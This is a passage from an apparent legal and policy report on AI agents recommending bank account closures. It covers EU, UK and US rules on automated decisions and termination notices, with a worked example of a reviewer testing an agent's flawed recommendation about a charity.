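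Much of this reasoning applies to an agent's exit recommendation. The Court named ending a contract as one of the uses, and a written recommendation to close the account indicates a result more directly than a number does. If analysts almost always accept such recommendations, the recommendation could count as the decision, whatever the bank's procedures call it.

The main difference is that OQ faced two organisations, whereas a bank that runs its own agent is responsible for both the recommendation and the approval. The customer can send a request to the bank, so the Court has no gap between two companies to close. A judge might then not need the SCHUFA reasoning and could ask only whether the analyst's approval was meaningful. SCHUFA matters more if the bank relies on a risk score or fraud warning from an outside company that makes its own assessment of the customer.

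A high approval rate can result from either careful or poor review. Suppose an agent recommends 1,000 exits and analysts reject 10. If 990 of the recommendations were sound, careful review would produce that result. But if an independent check found that 50 of the recommendations were wrong, the analysts must have missed at least 40 of them. The approval rate is 99% in both cases, so a court would also want to know what the analysts read and how long they spent on it.

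The mandatory closure policies described earlier are a clearer case. If software counts the suspicion reports and staff have no power to depart from the closure rule, a staff member's signature is unlikely to qualify as human involvement.

### What an explanation has to contain

A person subject to a decision covered by Article 22 can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

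The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and show which personal data it used and how. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, handing over an algorithm is not enough, and it may be appropriate to say how different data would have changed the result. If the organisation claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority to assess (Arthur Cox, 2025).

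For the Dublin café, a useful explanation might be that its risk score would have stayed below the threshold if the €40,000 had not left on the same day. The owner could then produce the invoice from the marquee company. But a launderer could learn from the same explanation how long to leave money in an account. The ruling concerned credit, where that danger is smaller, and the GDPR allows national laws to restrict access to information to protect crime prevention. The café owner should therefore expect less detail than a refused borrower.

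The Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which is harder to give when an agent was involved, because a language model's written reasons do not always accurately describe what produced its answer. A bank that copies those reasons into a letter may be giving the customer a plausible but inaccurate explanation. A record of the documents and transactions the agent used, together with the reviewer's own reasons, would be a firmer basis for the letter.

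### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states also resisted this change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the change's apparent removal from an early compromise text.

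The Council of the EU's later compromise draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, along with the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. But it would also help banks relying on the contract exception, because a decision could be necessary for a contract, and so open to automation, even if a human could have made it.

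Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations between them can't start before then, so the current Article 22 remains in force.

The May draft may have little effect on bank exits because it doesn't amend the AML regulation. Unless that changes, banks will have to provide meaningful human intervention in exits from July 2027, even if the GDPR becomes more permissive about automated decisions in general.

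### The UK after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The EU's AML regulation does not apply to UK banks' domestic business. The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

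Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. When a bank judges whether human involvement was meaningful, it must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, which includes calculating a risk score. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

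The old article generally prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, as describing the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards". A bank that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must have measures that:

- give the customer information about the decision
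- let the customer make representations
- let the customer obtain human intervention
- let the customer contest the decision

Under UK data protection law, the customer has to ask for human intervention, which may come after the exit. The future EU rule requires it for every exit covered. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 automated exits in a year and 3% of customers ask for a review. UK law would require a person to look at 300 of them, while the EU rule would require meaningful intervention in all 10,000. Probably few of the customers who are ill, speak little English or assume that a bank must have good reasons will ask.

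Slaughter and May notes that stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion and health. A bank generally needs the customer's explicit consent, or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest, to make a significant decision based even partly on such data without meaningful human involvement. An agent that reads news coverage of a politician could easily bring political opinions into an exit recommendation. This restriction would not apply if a person meaningfully reviewed the case, but the opinions could still influence the decision, as the Coutts committee showed.

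The Act also created a simplified legal basis for using personal data for certain recognised purposes, including preventing crime. A bank that relies on this basis, even partly, may not make a significant decision solely by automated means. It can avoid this restriction by relying on another basis instead, such as its duties under AML law.

#### What the ICO expects

The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* gives 29 May as the end of the consultation. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous guidance will remain available until the new version is final.

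The draft's general approach is close to the European one. In a summary for employers, Chambers explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change the outcome. By that test, an automated account closure is still automated if a complaints handler reviews the file afterwards, although that review can provide one of the safeguards. The ICO (2026) acknowledged in a draft impact assessment that there was evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. That evidence covers organisations in general, so it does not show how well banks do.

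#### The exemption for preventing crime

The Data Protection Act 2018 lets a bank withhold personal data from a customer if disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. The bank has to judge this case by case and may withhold only as much as it needs to, so the exemption would not cover a policy of refusing data to every customer whose account the bank has closed.

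The exemption has traditionally covered rights such as accessing and correcting data, but not the right to human intervention. A bank could therefore withhold its evidence of suspected laundering and still have to let a person reconsider an automated decision to close an account. The offence of tipping off limits what staff can say during that review. Separate UK rules require termination notices to give a sufficiently specific explanation, whether or not the bank used software. The section on notices covers the exceptions.

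### Companies and their owners

Data protection law protects living people, not companies. If the café owner is a sole trader, closing the account is a decision about the owner, and the GDPR or its UK equivalent applies. If the owner has set up a limited company, the account belongs to the company and the protection is doubtful. The bank's file will still contain personal data about the owner, who can ask to see it. The owner might also argue that closing the company's account significantly affected them personally, for example by ending their only income. That argument seems stronger if the agent based its recommendation on the owner's history rather than the company's payments.

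The EU's AML regulation may treat companies better. Article 76(5) gives the right to an explanation and a challenge to "the customer", a word that elsewhere in the regulation includes companies. But the article is titled "Processing of personal data", so a bank could argue that all of it concerns individuals. Under that reading, a sole trader could challenge an account closure but an otherwise identical incorporated business could not, which would be odd. The wording favours companies, but they can't be sure of the right until a court or AMLA confirms it.

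### Why the AI Act adds little

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, and an agent that recommends closing accounts because of financial crime risk is probably not one of them. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* includes creditworthiness and access to essential services among the high-risk areas, but the Act's detailed list under that heading covers public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance and emergency calls. It doesn't mention bank accounts, and its entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

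The same system could fall into the high-risk class if a bank used it to decide on loans, but the EU has postponed the duties that would then apply to 2 December 2027.

One of the Act's prohibitions could matter sooner because it is already in force. It bans the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act still allows systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. An agent that examines specific suspicious payments should therefore comply. A bank would find it much harder to defend a prediction based only on a customer's nationality, age and occupation.

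### The position in the United States

US federal law gives customers no comparable right to have a person review an account closure. As the previous section described, the OCC and FDIC declined even to require written reasons. Many state privacy laws exempt banks, or the financial data that federal privacy law covers.

Customers have a narrower right under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If a bank closes an account because of a report from a consumer reporting company, it must tell the customer, who can then dispute errors in the report. This could help someone whom another bank had wrongly recorded as a fraudster, but it does not help when an agent bases its recommendation on the bank's own records.

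### One exit under three legal systems

Suppose a café owner trades as an individual, and an AI agent recommends closing the owner's account because of unexplained payments. An analyst approves the closure after reading only the agent's summary, and the bank has also filed a suspicion report. The table gives the likely legal position in each jurisdiction.

| Question | EU | UK | US (federal law) |
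|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person review the exit? | Yes, from 10 July 2027; until then, the GDPR restricts solely automated exits | Only if the owner asks, and only if the original decision lacked meaningful human involvement | No |
| Is the analyst's approval enough? | Probably not | Probably not, so the four safeguards apply | The law sets no test |
| Can the owner get an explanation? | Yes, but not of the suspicion report | Yes, but the bank can withhold what would prejudice crime prevention | No general right |
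| Can the owner challenge the exit with the bank? | Yes, but not the report | Yes | The owner can complain but has no right to human review |
| What if the café is a limited company? | The AML regulation may still apply; the GDPR mostly does not | The safeguards mostly do not apply | It makes little difference |
| Does AI law add anything? | The AI Act probably does not class the agent as high-risk | The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act | There is no federal equivalent of the AI Act |

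## How to review a recommended exit

From July 2027 EU law will require meaningful human intervention in exits that involve AI, but it leaves banks to decide what the reviewer should do with the file. The fullest official guidance on what should come before an exit is the European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Guidelines on effective ML/TF risk management and access to financial services* (2023), where ML/TF stands for money laundering and terrorist financing. The EBA held the EU's AML powers over the financial sector until the end of 2025. According to its *Strengthening EU Financial Integrity* (2026), the guidelines stay in force until AMLA replaces them, and the two bodies plan joint guidelines on de-risking.

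The EBA's guidelines don't bind UK banks, but a UK bank can use the same method. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, takes a similar position in its *Best Practices Paper on Combating the Abuse of Non Profit Organisations* (2023). The FATF accepts exits decided case by case, where the bank cannot mitigate the risk.

Neither body sets out a full sequence for the person reviewing a recommendation. A workable order is:

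1. Read the source records before the recommendation.
2. Name the exact ground for exit.
3. Test each fact, and the innocent explanation for it.
4. Decide whether to question the customer.
5. Consider measures short of exit.
6. Weigh the harm.
7. Decide.
8. Record the reasons.

### The charity's file

A hypothetical British charity supports two clinics in a country at war. It has used the same bank for nine years. Its income is about £160,000 a year, from 640 monthly donors, a £60,000 government grant and a few events. It buys medical supplies in Britain and sends roughly £15,000 a quarter abroad for wages and fuel.

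In April the bank's AI agent recommends an exit, with high confidence, because of "terrorist financing risk outside appetite". It gives four findings:

- The charity made 11 payments abroad in ten weeks, worth £46,200 in total. Each was between £3,900 and £4,500, which the agent calls possible structuring.
- The money went towards a conflict area, mostly through a money transfer company in a neighbouring country.
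- The clinics' local manager has the same name as a man on the UK sanctions list.
- The charity paid in £6,800 in cash on one day.

All four are accurate as far as they go, and a busy reviewer could confirm them in five minutes and approve the exit.

### Reading the records before the recommendation

The reviewer should start with the payment list, the account-opening papers, the last annual review, the correspondence and the sanctions entry, and write a few lines on what they show before opening the agent's narrative. This may take longer than reading the narrative first, but it gives the reviewer a view of their own to compare the narrative with. The narrative can still point to something a tired person would miss.

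The reviewer reads the charity's correspondence and finds a February email that the agent left out. In it, the treasurer told the bank that shelling had damaged one of the clinics and that the charity was launching an appeal. The account received £52,000 in donations over the following month. The reviewer's provisional note reads: "Spending rose after income rose. Why so many small payments? One went to an individual."

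If the access log shows that a reviewer opened only the summary, this step didn't happen. A provisional note that repeats the agent's phrases is also a bad sign.

#### What experiments on reviewers have found

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the research, including Passi and Vorvoreanu's review of about 60 studies, which found that users tend to accept AI advice without checking it adequately. Language models may make this worse, because a fluent explanation makes the advice seem more credible. This research supports reading the records first, but only indirectly.

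It is less clear how strongly automation bias affects professionals. Of the studies collected in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts tasks close to their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. Some of the reported bias may therefore come from participants who had little reason to try.

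An experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also supports this. It compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task, after five practice rounds with feedback. The analysis covered only easy trials in which the AI gave wrong advice. The West Point group had about 61% lower odds of following that advice, after adjustment for age, sex, trust in AI, practice scores and other factors (logit coefficient −0.937, standard error 0.371). If 30% of the public followed a wrong recommendation, about 14% of the West Point group would. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 81% lower odds, and the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the kind of person who goes to West Point.

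The closest evidence from AML work comes from a deployment, not a controlled experiment. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), three full-time analysts spent a month investigating suspected money mules using narratives written by a language model, while alerts rose from 211 a month to 302. They reported that the narratives reduced their mental effort and let them judge whether an alert was plausible before committing to a full investigation. This is the opposite of reading the records first, and their feedback doesn't show whether they made more mistakes.

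A bank could save the reviewer's provisional note and count how often reviewers change their initial judgement after reading the explanation for a recommended exit. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) logged these changes as participants sorted real cybersecurity alerts from false ones under four styles of explanation. A bank could also try giving reviewers explanations about fairness. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), such explanations made participants' parole decisions fairer when they had AI recommendations. That study measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, so its measure also counts agreement with good advice.

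Much of this doesn't carry over to account closures. In an identification task, the researcher knows the right answer, but a bank seldom learns whether a customer it exited was innocent. Its reviewers therefore get little of the feedback that the West Point participants had during practice. They also face the incentives towards closure described earlier, so an expert who spots a weak recommendation might approve it anyway. Experiments on attention would not detect that.

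### Naming the exact ground

Different grounds for exit have different consequences. If the law requires the exit, there is no point in discussing transaction limits. If the ground is that the customer hasn't supplied a document, receiving it may resolve the problem. A reviewer who suspects money laundering or terrorist financing must report it to the nominated officer whether or not the account stays open.

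| Ground | What the file should contain | Sign of a weak case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to exit | The legal provision and the fact that triggers it | Nobody can name the provision |
| Suspected serious crime | Particular transactions and why they suggest a crime | A known pattern of laundering, with no link to this customer's payments |
| Failed due diligence | What the bank asked for, when, and which alternatives it would accept | One general letter, then "no response" |
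| Risk beyond the bank's limits | The written limit, and how the customer exceeds it even with controls | "Outside appetite" |
| Cost | Hours spent, and how many of the alerts were sound | Most of the cost came from the bank's own false alerts |
| Conduct | What the customer did and when | "Abusive", with no incident |
| Reputation | A material harm to the bank, under its own definition | A press cutting about lawful opinions |

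The reviewer should pick the one ground that would justify the exit by itself. Listing several gives the bank a fallback if one fails, but it also lets three weak grounds pass for a strong one. Banks' existing labels for the reasons behind exits are poor. In its 2024 review, the FCA found that many firms had recorded large numbers of refusals and closures under "other", and several had to change their recorded reasons after a manual check of the files.

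The agent's phrase for the charity mixes up at least three grounds. If the name match were right, the bank would have to block payments to the manager and report the match, which is a different duty from closing the account. If the small payments were an attempt to hide something, the ground would be suspected crime. The remaining ground is risk beyond the bank's limits, so the reviewer looks up the limit. The bank's policy rules out customers whose payments into conflict areas it cannot trace to their final use, and the reviewer can test whether this applies to the charity.

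### Testing each fact and its innocent explanation

The EBA tells banks to distinguish the risk of a category of customers from the risk of an individual customer within it. Its *Guidelines amending the ML/TF Risk Factors Guidelines in relation to NPO* (2023) list what a bank should understand about a charity: who controls and funds it, what it does, which groups it helps, where it works and what payments to expect. Reliance on cash or on intermediaries the charity can't oversee raises the risk, while external audits, published accounts and government funding lower it.

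FATF adds that a bank shouldn't treat a charity as high-risk just because it works with cash or in a country in great need. Britain's rules on high-risk countries also leave room for judgement. The government's *Money laundering advisory notice* says the depth of enhanced checks should be proportionate to each customer's risk.

The reviewer also needs something to compare the activity with before calling it "unusual". For the charity, the sensible comparison is with its own past activity and with what it told the bank to expect. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG) writes the UK industry's AML guidance. It revised the guidance in September 2026, partly to clarify the word "unusually" in the rule on risk controls, according to A&O Shearman's *JMLSG publishes revisions to Part 1 of AML/CFT guidance* (2026).

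| Agent's finding | What the records show | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 11 payments of £3,900 to £4,500 | Ten, worth £42,000, went to the transfer company; one, of £4,200, went to an individual | Why the payments were so small, and who the individual is |
| Conflict area | The charity declared the clinics and the payment route when it opened the account | Whether the money arrived |
| Name match | The sanctioned man was born in 1961; the manager's passport gives 1988 and a different birthplace | Nothing |
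| £6,800 in cash | The charity pays in a similar sum every year after its fundraising dinner | Nothing |

The "structuring" label is also doubtful. Britain has no rule that makes banks report every payment abroad above £5,000, so the charity had no such limit to stay under. The agent identified a pattern but did not check what the charity would gain from it.

Name matches need particular care. Representatives of Muslim communities told the FCA they were concerned that applicants with a "Muslim-sounding" name were more likely to be refused an account. FATF warns that banks may need human oversight of algorithms to avoid perpetuating religious and ethnic bias. To provide that oversight, a reviewer needs to check the date of birth before accepting a match.

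A reviewer can't check every line of a long file and only needs to check the facts that the recommendation depends on. The most common mistake is to confirm only that the payments happened. Another is to write "no satisfactory explanation" when nobody has asked for one.

### Deciding whether to question the customer

Often only the customer can explain a payment, but asking about it could prompt a guilty customer to move the money or prepare a false invoice, and a careless question could reveal a suspicion report. Asking makes most sense when the answer could change the decision and the customer can give evidence the bank can check. If several victims have already reported being scammed into paying money into the account, a question may do little except warn the customer.

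American banks may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions with a customer, under the September 2026 clarification from FinCEN and the banking regulators. In Britain, asking a neutral question about what a payment was for is ordinary due diligence, but if a suspicion report already exists, the reviewer should agree the wording of the question with the nominated officer.

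Software can help a reviewer decide what to ask. The system in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) gives cited evidence and a statement of uncertainty with each recommendation, and lists the missing facts that would materially change the recommendation. If such a system identifies a document that would reverse its recommendation, the reviewer should probably ask for it before approving an exit.

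The reviewer sends the charity's treasurer five questions and allows 14 days:

- Why did the payments become more frequent in February?
- Why was each one below £4,500?
- Who received the £4,200, and why did it not go through the transfer company?
- What receipts or delivery notes show how the clinics used the money?
- How does the charity make sure its payments comply with sanctions?

The letter doesn't ask for patients' names. FATF lists identity checks on the people a charity helps among its examples of bad practice, because they can endanger those people and compromise the charity's neutrality. Nor does the bank summon the trustees. Charities told the FCA that banks had repeatedly required every signatory to come into a branch to change the signatories, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. (Some charities make life hard for banks too. The FCA heard of one with more than 100 trustees.)

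The treasurer replies on the ninth day and encloses a letter from the transfer company, which has capped each payment at £4,500 since January because it is short of cash in the town. Receipts account for £39,400 of the £42,000. The individual is a cousin of the clinics' pharmacist, who bought generator fuel during a week when the transfer company's office was shut, and the fuel invoice is for £4,050. The charity's grant agreement requires it to check partners against sanctions lists, and its auditor has looked at those checks.

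Together the documents cover £43,450 of the £46,200, or 94%. The treasurer also cites the UN's humanitarian exemptions. The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) says these apply across all UN sanctions regimes, under Security Council resolutions of 2022 and 2024. The reviewer still has to check whether they cover this charity, because the EBA expects evidence that gives "reasonable assurance".

The most common mistake at this step is to ask the customer for "further information" without saying what would satisfy the bank. Sometimes the bank asks good questions, but the answers never reach the person who decides.

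### Measures short of exit

The charity's answers explain most of the pattern, but the payment through a private person's account remains a weakness. Under the EBA's guidelines, a bank should not end a relationship until it has considered and rejected "all possible mitigating measures that could reasonably be applied in the particular case". The bank's policies should list the options in advance, and these must include at least adjusting the level of monitoring and, where national law allows, targeted restrictions on products.

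| Measure | When it suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More documents | One identifiable fact is missing | The customer may be unable to get them, or safe disclosure may be impossible |
| Transaction limits | The risk lies in the size, number or destination of payments | A customer can split payments, and honest ones may outgrow the limit |
| Removing one product | One service, such as foreign transfers, creates the risk | It may be the service the customer needs most |
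| Closer monitoring | The activity makes sense now but could change | It costs the bank more and may raise more false alerts |
| Basic bank account | A consumer's full account is too risky | Companies and charities don't qualify, and the bank must still refuse if AML law requires it |

For particularly vulnerable customers, such as refugees, the EBA suggests more detailed limits. A bank can cap monthly turnover or deposit size, block cash withdrawals outside the EU, or restrict payments from people it hasn't verified. Before monitoring a customer more closely, the bank should work out what payments to expect, so that it can recognise any that don't fit. AMLA (2026) has consulted on new monitoring guidelines, which may eventually replace this part of the EBA's advice.

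FATF's guidance on financial inclusion gives an example from Singapore, where retail banks offer limited accounts to higher-risk people who would otherwise be turned away, including those convicted of serious financial crime. The accounts cover basic needs under enhanced monitoring. If a bank can serve a convicted fraudster this way, it should need a good reason to conclude that only closing the account would work for a customer with a few unexplained transfers.

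Restricting an account instead of closing it works poorly in some cases. A mule account with a £500 limit can still be used to launder money. Some banks also lack the staff to approve payments by hand, and a condition that nobody enforces doesn't reduce the risk. Such a bank may be right to close an account that a larger bank would keep open, but the reviewer should record which control is missing.

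FATF suggests three measures for charities: the bank's consent for particular transactions, a ban on certain types of transaction, and agreed payment routes. The reviewer uses all three here. The charity may send money abroad only through the named transfer company and may not pay into individuals' accounts abroad. Bank staff must approve any transfers above £20,000 in a month before they are sent. The treasurer will also send receipts every quarter.

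A reviewer has probably skipped this step if the file contains the words "no mitigation available" without naming any measure, or if every file contains the same list of rejected measures in the same words.

### Weighing the harm and deciding

Harm to the customer matters when the evidence is doubtful or the bank has a choice about whether to exit. It can't override a legal duty to exit, and it is no reason to keep a customer who is laundering money. The reviewer should consider what would happen if the bank wrongly exited the customer and if it wrongly kept them.

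For the charity, the first mistake would stop wages at two clinics. The charity can't fall back on a basic account. Its 640 donors each give £12 a month by standing order, and all of them would have to set up a new payment. If a quarter didn't, the charity would lose about £23,000 a year. The second mistake could let money reach an armed group. That would be worse, but the documents make it unlikely and the conditions limit how much could get there.

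An exit might not reduce the overall risk of financial crime. FATF warns that closing charities' accounts can push money out of the regulated system, where nobody can trace it. A charity might send couriers with cash instead. The bank's risk would then fall while the overall risk rose, and a reviewer who looks only at the bank's position would miss that. If the recommendation uses a stock sentence such as "the customer may seek alternative banking arrangements", with no sign that anyone considered whether this customer could find any, that is evidence that nobody weighed the harm.

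The reviewer can then keep the account as it is, keep it with conditions, postpone the decision to a fixed date, or close it. Postponing is reasonable when a specific document is on its way, but without a fixed date it leaves the customer under suspicion indefinitely. *How to exit a customer and minimise separation anxiety*, an article by the law firm Collas Crill, lists non-binding principles for exits, including that someone with sufficient authority should review the decision before the bank communicates it. A reviewer who can approve an exit with one click in the bank's software but needs a manager's signature to reject it has little authority to disagree.

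The reviewer keeps the charity as a customer, with the conditions above and another review in six months. An exit would have been fair, even without proof of a crime, if the treasurer had twice failed to show where the £42,000 went. The charity would then have exceeded the bank's written limit, and no condition on future payments would have fixed that.

### Recording the reasons

The EBA expects banks to document every refusal or exit, with the reason, and to be ready to give the record to their supervisor. Its background notes extend this to decisions to apply mitigating measures. The EBA argues that records let a bank check its own practice and defend itself if a customer complains.

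The reviewer's note on the charity might read:

> The account should stay open, with conditions. The name match is wrong because the sanctioned man was born in 1961 and the clinics' manager was born in 1988. Payments rose because an appeal raised £52,000 after shelling damaged a clinic. They were small because the transfer company caps each one at £4,500 (letter on file). Documents account for £43,450 of the £46,200 in payments. One payment of £4,200 went through a private account, which the charity could not properly control. Our policy does not allow payments we cannot trace. The account will meet that policy if the charity uses the approved route, makes no payments to individuals abroad, gets consent to send more than £20,000 a month and provides receipts every quarter. The agent's summary omitted the treasurer's February email.

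A weaker approval might read, "Customer displays terrorist financing typologies, including structured payments to a high-risk jurisdiction and an adverse name match. Outside risk appetite." That text would fit hundreds of charities. It also keeps the false name match on record, and the next analyst or agent to open the file could treat it as an established concern.

A useful test is whether a colleague could tell which file the reason belongs to if the customer's name were removed. Another is to compare the reviewer's wording with the agent's. Some overlap is natural because both describe the same payments, but a copied paragraph doesn't show that the reviewer thought about the case separately. The reviewer should also record where they disagreed with the agent. The last sentence of the charity's note does this, so whoever maintains the system can find out why it missed the email.

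### Whether banks can afford this

One objection is that banks can't do all this for every exit. The charity's case might take a reviewer six hours over three weeks, and most customers facing an exit don't have a helpful treasurer as the charity does.

Spending three hours reviewing each of the 473,556 financial crime exits by UK banks and building societies in 2024/25 would take about 1.4 million hours, or roughly 860 full-time jobs. That is around 4% of the 20,000 or so financial crime posts at those firms. At £45 an hour, each review would cost £135. The total would be higher because reviewers would also have to read the recommendations they reject, and good reviewers may cost more than £45 an hour, but analysts already do some of this work. Cost alone doesn't seem a good reason to approve exits without reading them, though £135 is a lot to spend on an account that earns the bank £20 a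 year.

Banks also don't need to spend the same time on every case. Suppose that out of 100 recommended exits, 70 are clear mule accounts that take 20 minutes each, 25 take two hours each and five take eight hours each. The total is about 113 hours, compared with 300 if every case took three hours. Reviewers have to check the source records even in a 20-minute review, because a glance at the summary is unlikely to count as meaningful intervention.

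Choosing which cases get the short review is difficult. An agent's confidence is a bad guide, because confident mistakes would get the least attention. Facts about the customer and the evidence are safer guides. A case should get a longer review if the account is the customer's only one, if it pays other people's wages, if the evidence rests on a name or a news report, or if the customer has offered an explanation that nobody has checked. The charity would meet nearly all of these conditions, despite the agent's high confidence.

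When money is leaving the account, the need for speed is a stronger objection to a full review than cost. Collas Crill accepts that banks sometimes have to act too quickly to follow its principles. A bank that sees a scam in progress can restrict the account first and review the exit afterwards. The full review should start the same day, because a restriction can stop wages just as a closure can.

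## Giving notice and reasons without revealing a suspicion report

Once a reviewer confirms a closure, what a UK bank has to tell the customer depends on when the customer opened the account and why the bank is closing it. Ministers promised stronger rules in July 2023, after the Coutts dispute. The resulting regulations, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), took effect on 28 April 2026. They give many customers a right to 90 days' notice and a specific explanation, but a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect serious crime does not have to provide either.

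### Which accounts the new rules cover

A current account runs under a framework contract, the legal term for a standing agreement that covers every payment the customer makes. Regulation 51B sets the new rules for framework contracts that have no fixed end and began on or after 28 April 2026. Earlier contracts come under regulation 51A, which keeps the old minimum of two months' notice and doesn't require a reason.

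The café in the earlier examples has had its account for six years, so a letter giving two months' notice and no reason could still be lawful. An identical café that opened its account in May 2026 would have a right to 90 days' notice and an explanation. Banks can choose to apply the new rules to older accounts too, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *New termination provisions for PSR contracts* and Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*. If a bank doesn't, the rules will reach its customers slowly, because people often keep the same account for many years.

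Regulation 40(7) of the Payment Services Regulations 2017 lets a provider and its customer agree that the new rights will not apply, unless the customer is a consumer, a micro-enterprise or a small charity. A micro-enterprise has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of up to €2 million. A café with twelve staff could therefore sign the rights away in the bank's standard terms without noticing. In HM Treasury's *Payment service contract termination rule changes* (2023), the government said that firms should still offer 90 days' notice and tailored reasons as standard practice, but this is only an expectation. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the rules also exclude payment contracts that are consumer credit agreements.

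Basic bank accounts have similar rules in the Payment Accounts Regulations 2015, which already limited the grounds for closing them. Where the bank has to give notice, the minimum is now 90 days for contracts from 28 April 2026 and two months for older ones. If the bank tells the holder of a newer account its grounds, the explanation must be as specific as regulation 51B requires, unless giving it would be unlawful. The same standard applies when a bank gives reasons for refusing someone a basic account. The new rules give no such right to people refused an ordinary account.

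### What the notice has to contain

Under regulation 51B, the bank must give reasons that are "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand why it is ending the contract. It must also tell the customer how to complain to the bank and whether they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

The government deliberately left the wording to banks. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Contract Terminations Amendment) Regulations 2024 Policy note* (2024), written for an earlier draft with the same test, allows banks to use standard reason codes if they are specific enough. Telling a customer that they breached the "Acceptable Use Policy" is not enough unless the bank identifies which part they breached and why. The 2023 statement says that a bank ending a contract because of cost or reputational risk should say so.

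By this standard, the café owner would learn almost nothing from "outside our risk appetite". A better reason would be that the bank no longer serves businesses that take more than half their income in cash, and that the café took 70%. The owner could then check the figure and might be able to show that the bank had counted some card payments as cash.

HM Treasury chose 90 days to give customers more time to complain and find another bank. If the café owner complained on the first day and the bank took its full eight weeks to reply, the owner would have 34 days left before the account closed, compared with about five under the two-month rule.

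Longer notice helps less if the letter arrives late. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5635188*, Lloyds gave a customer living abroad 65 days' notice in a letter dated 24 October 2024. He received it in January, after the bank had closed his accounts. The ombudsman did not hold the bank responsible for the postal delay. A 90-day notice period would have ended on 22 January, so he would have had about three weeks at most to act.

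Banks can't use contract terms to avoid the new rules. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5592738*, a dispute under the old rules, Lloyds argued that its terms let it close an account without notice or explanation. To do this under a newer contract, the bank would need one of the exceptions in the regulations, a conflicting legal duty, or a right under general contract law. HM Treasury says contract law might allow a bank to end the agreement if, for example, the customer has not put right a serious breach.

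### Exits that require no notice

Regulation 51C removes the whole duty in five situations, so the bank doesn't have to give the customer notice, a waiting period, reasons or information about complaints.

The exception for failed due diligence applies when AML law requires the bank to carry out checks and it is "unable" to do so, so an incomplete file alone isn't enough. If the bank asked the café owner twice for proof of address and got no answer, it may well be unable to complete the checks. If it sent a vague request for "further information" and closed the account a week later, it would have trouble showing that it couldn't complete them. When the exception applies, the regulation doesn't entitle the customer to an explanation, though a customer who never saw the request may need one most.

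The serious crime exception applies when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use its payment service in connection with a serious crime. The definition relies on a list in the Serious Crime Act 2007 that includes fraud and money laundering. Since people can launder the proceeds of any crime, the exception is broader than it might seem. The bank doesn't need to suspect the customer. A café that unknowingly took payment from a fraudster could fall within the exception, because the account was used in connection with the fraud.

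Even so, a risk score would not normally be enough to meet the exception, which requires grounds for suspecting that this account is connected to a crime. A high score shows only that the customer resembles others who caused trouble. A reviewer should be able to point to particular payments or other evidence and explain the connection.

The other exceptions are:

- **Immigration.** The Immigration Act 2014 requires the bank to close the account.
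- **Official orders.** The FCA, the Treasury or a Secretary of State uses legal powers to require the bank to end the contract.
- **Offences in the customer's trade.** The bank reasonably believes that the customer probably committed an offence while supplying goods or services to someone else, and used the payment service in connection with it.

HM Treasury described the trade exception as a limited measure for businesses such as card processors, whose customers have their own customers, but its wording is much broader. A café that sold wine without a licence and took payment by card might lose its right to notice, although few people would call that money laundering or a serious crime.

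### Exits that require reasons but not 90 days

Regulation 51D lets the bank shorten the notice period in two situations but still requires it to send the notice, with reasons, without delay after its decision.

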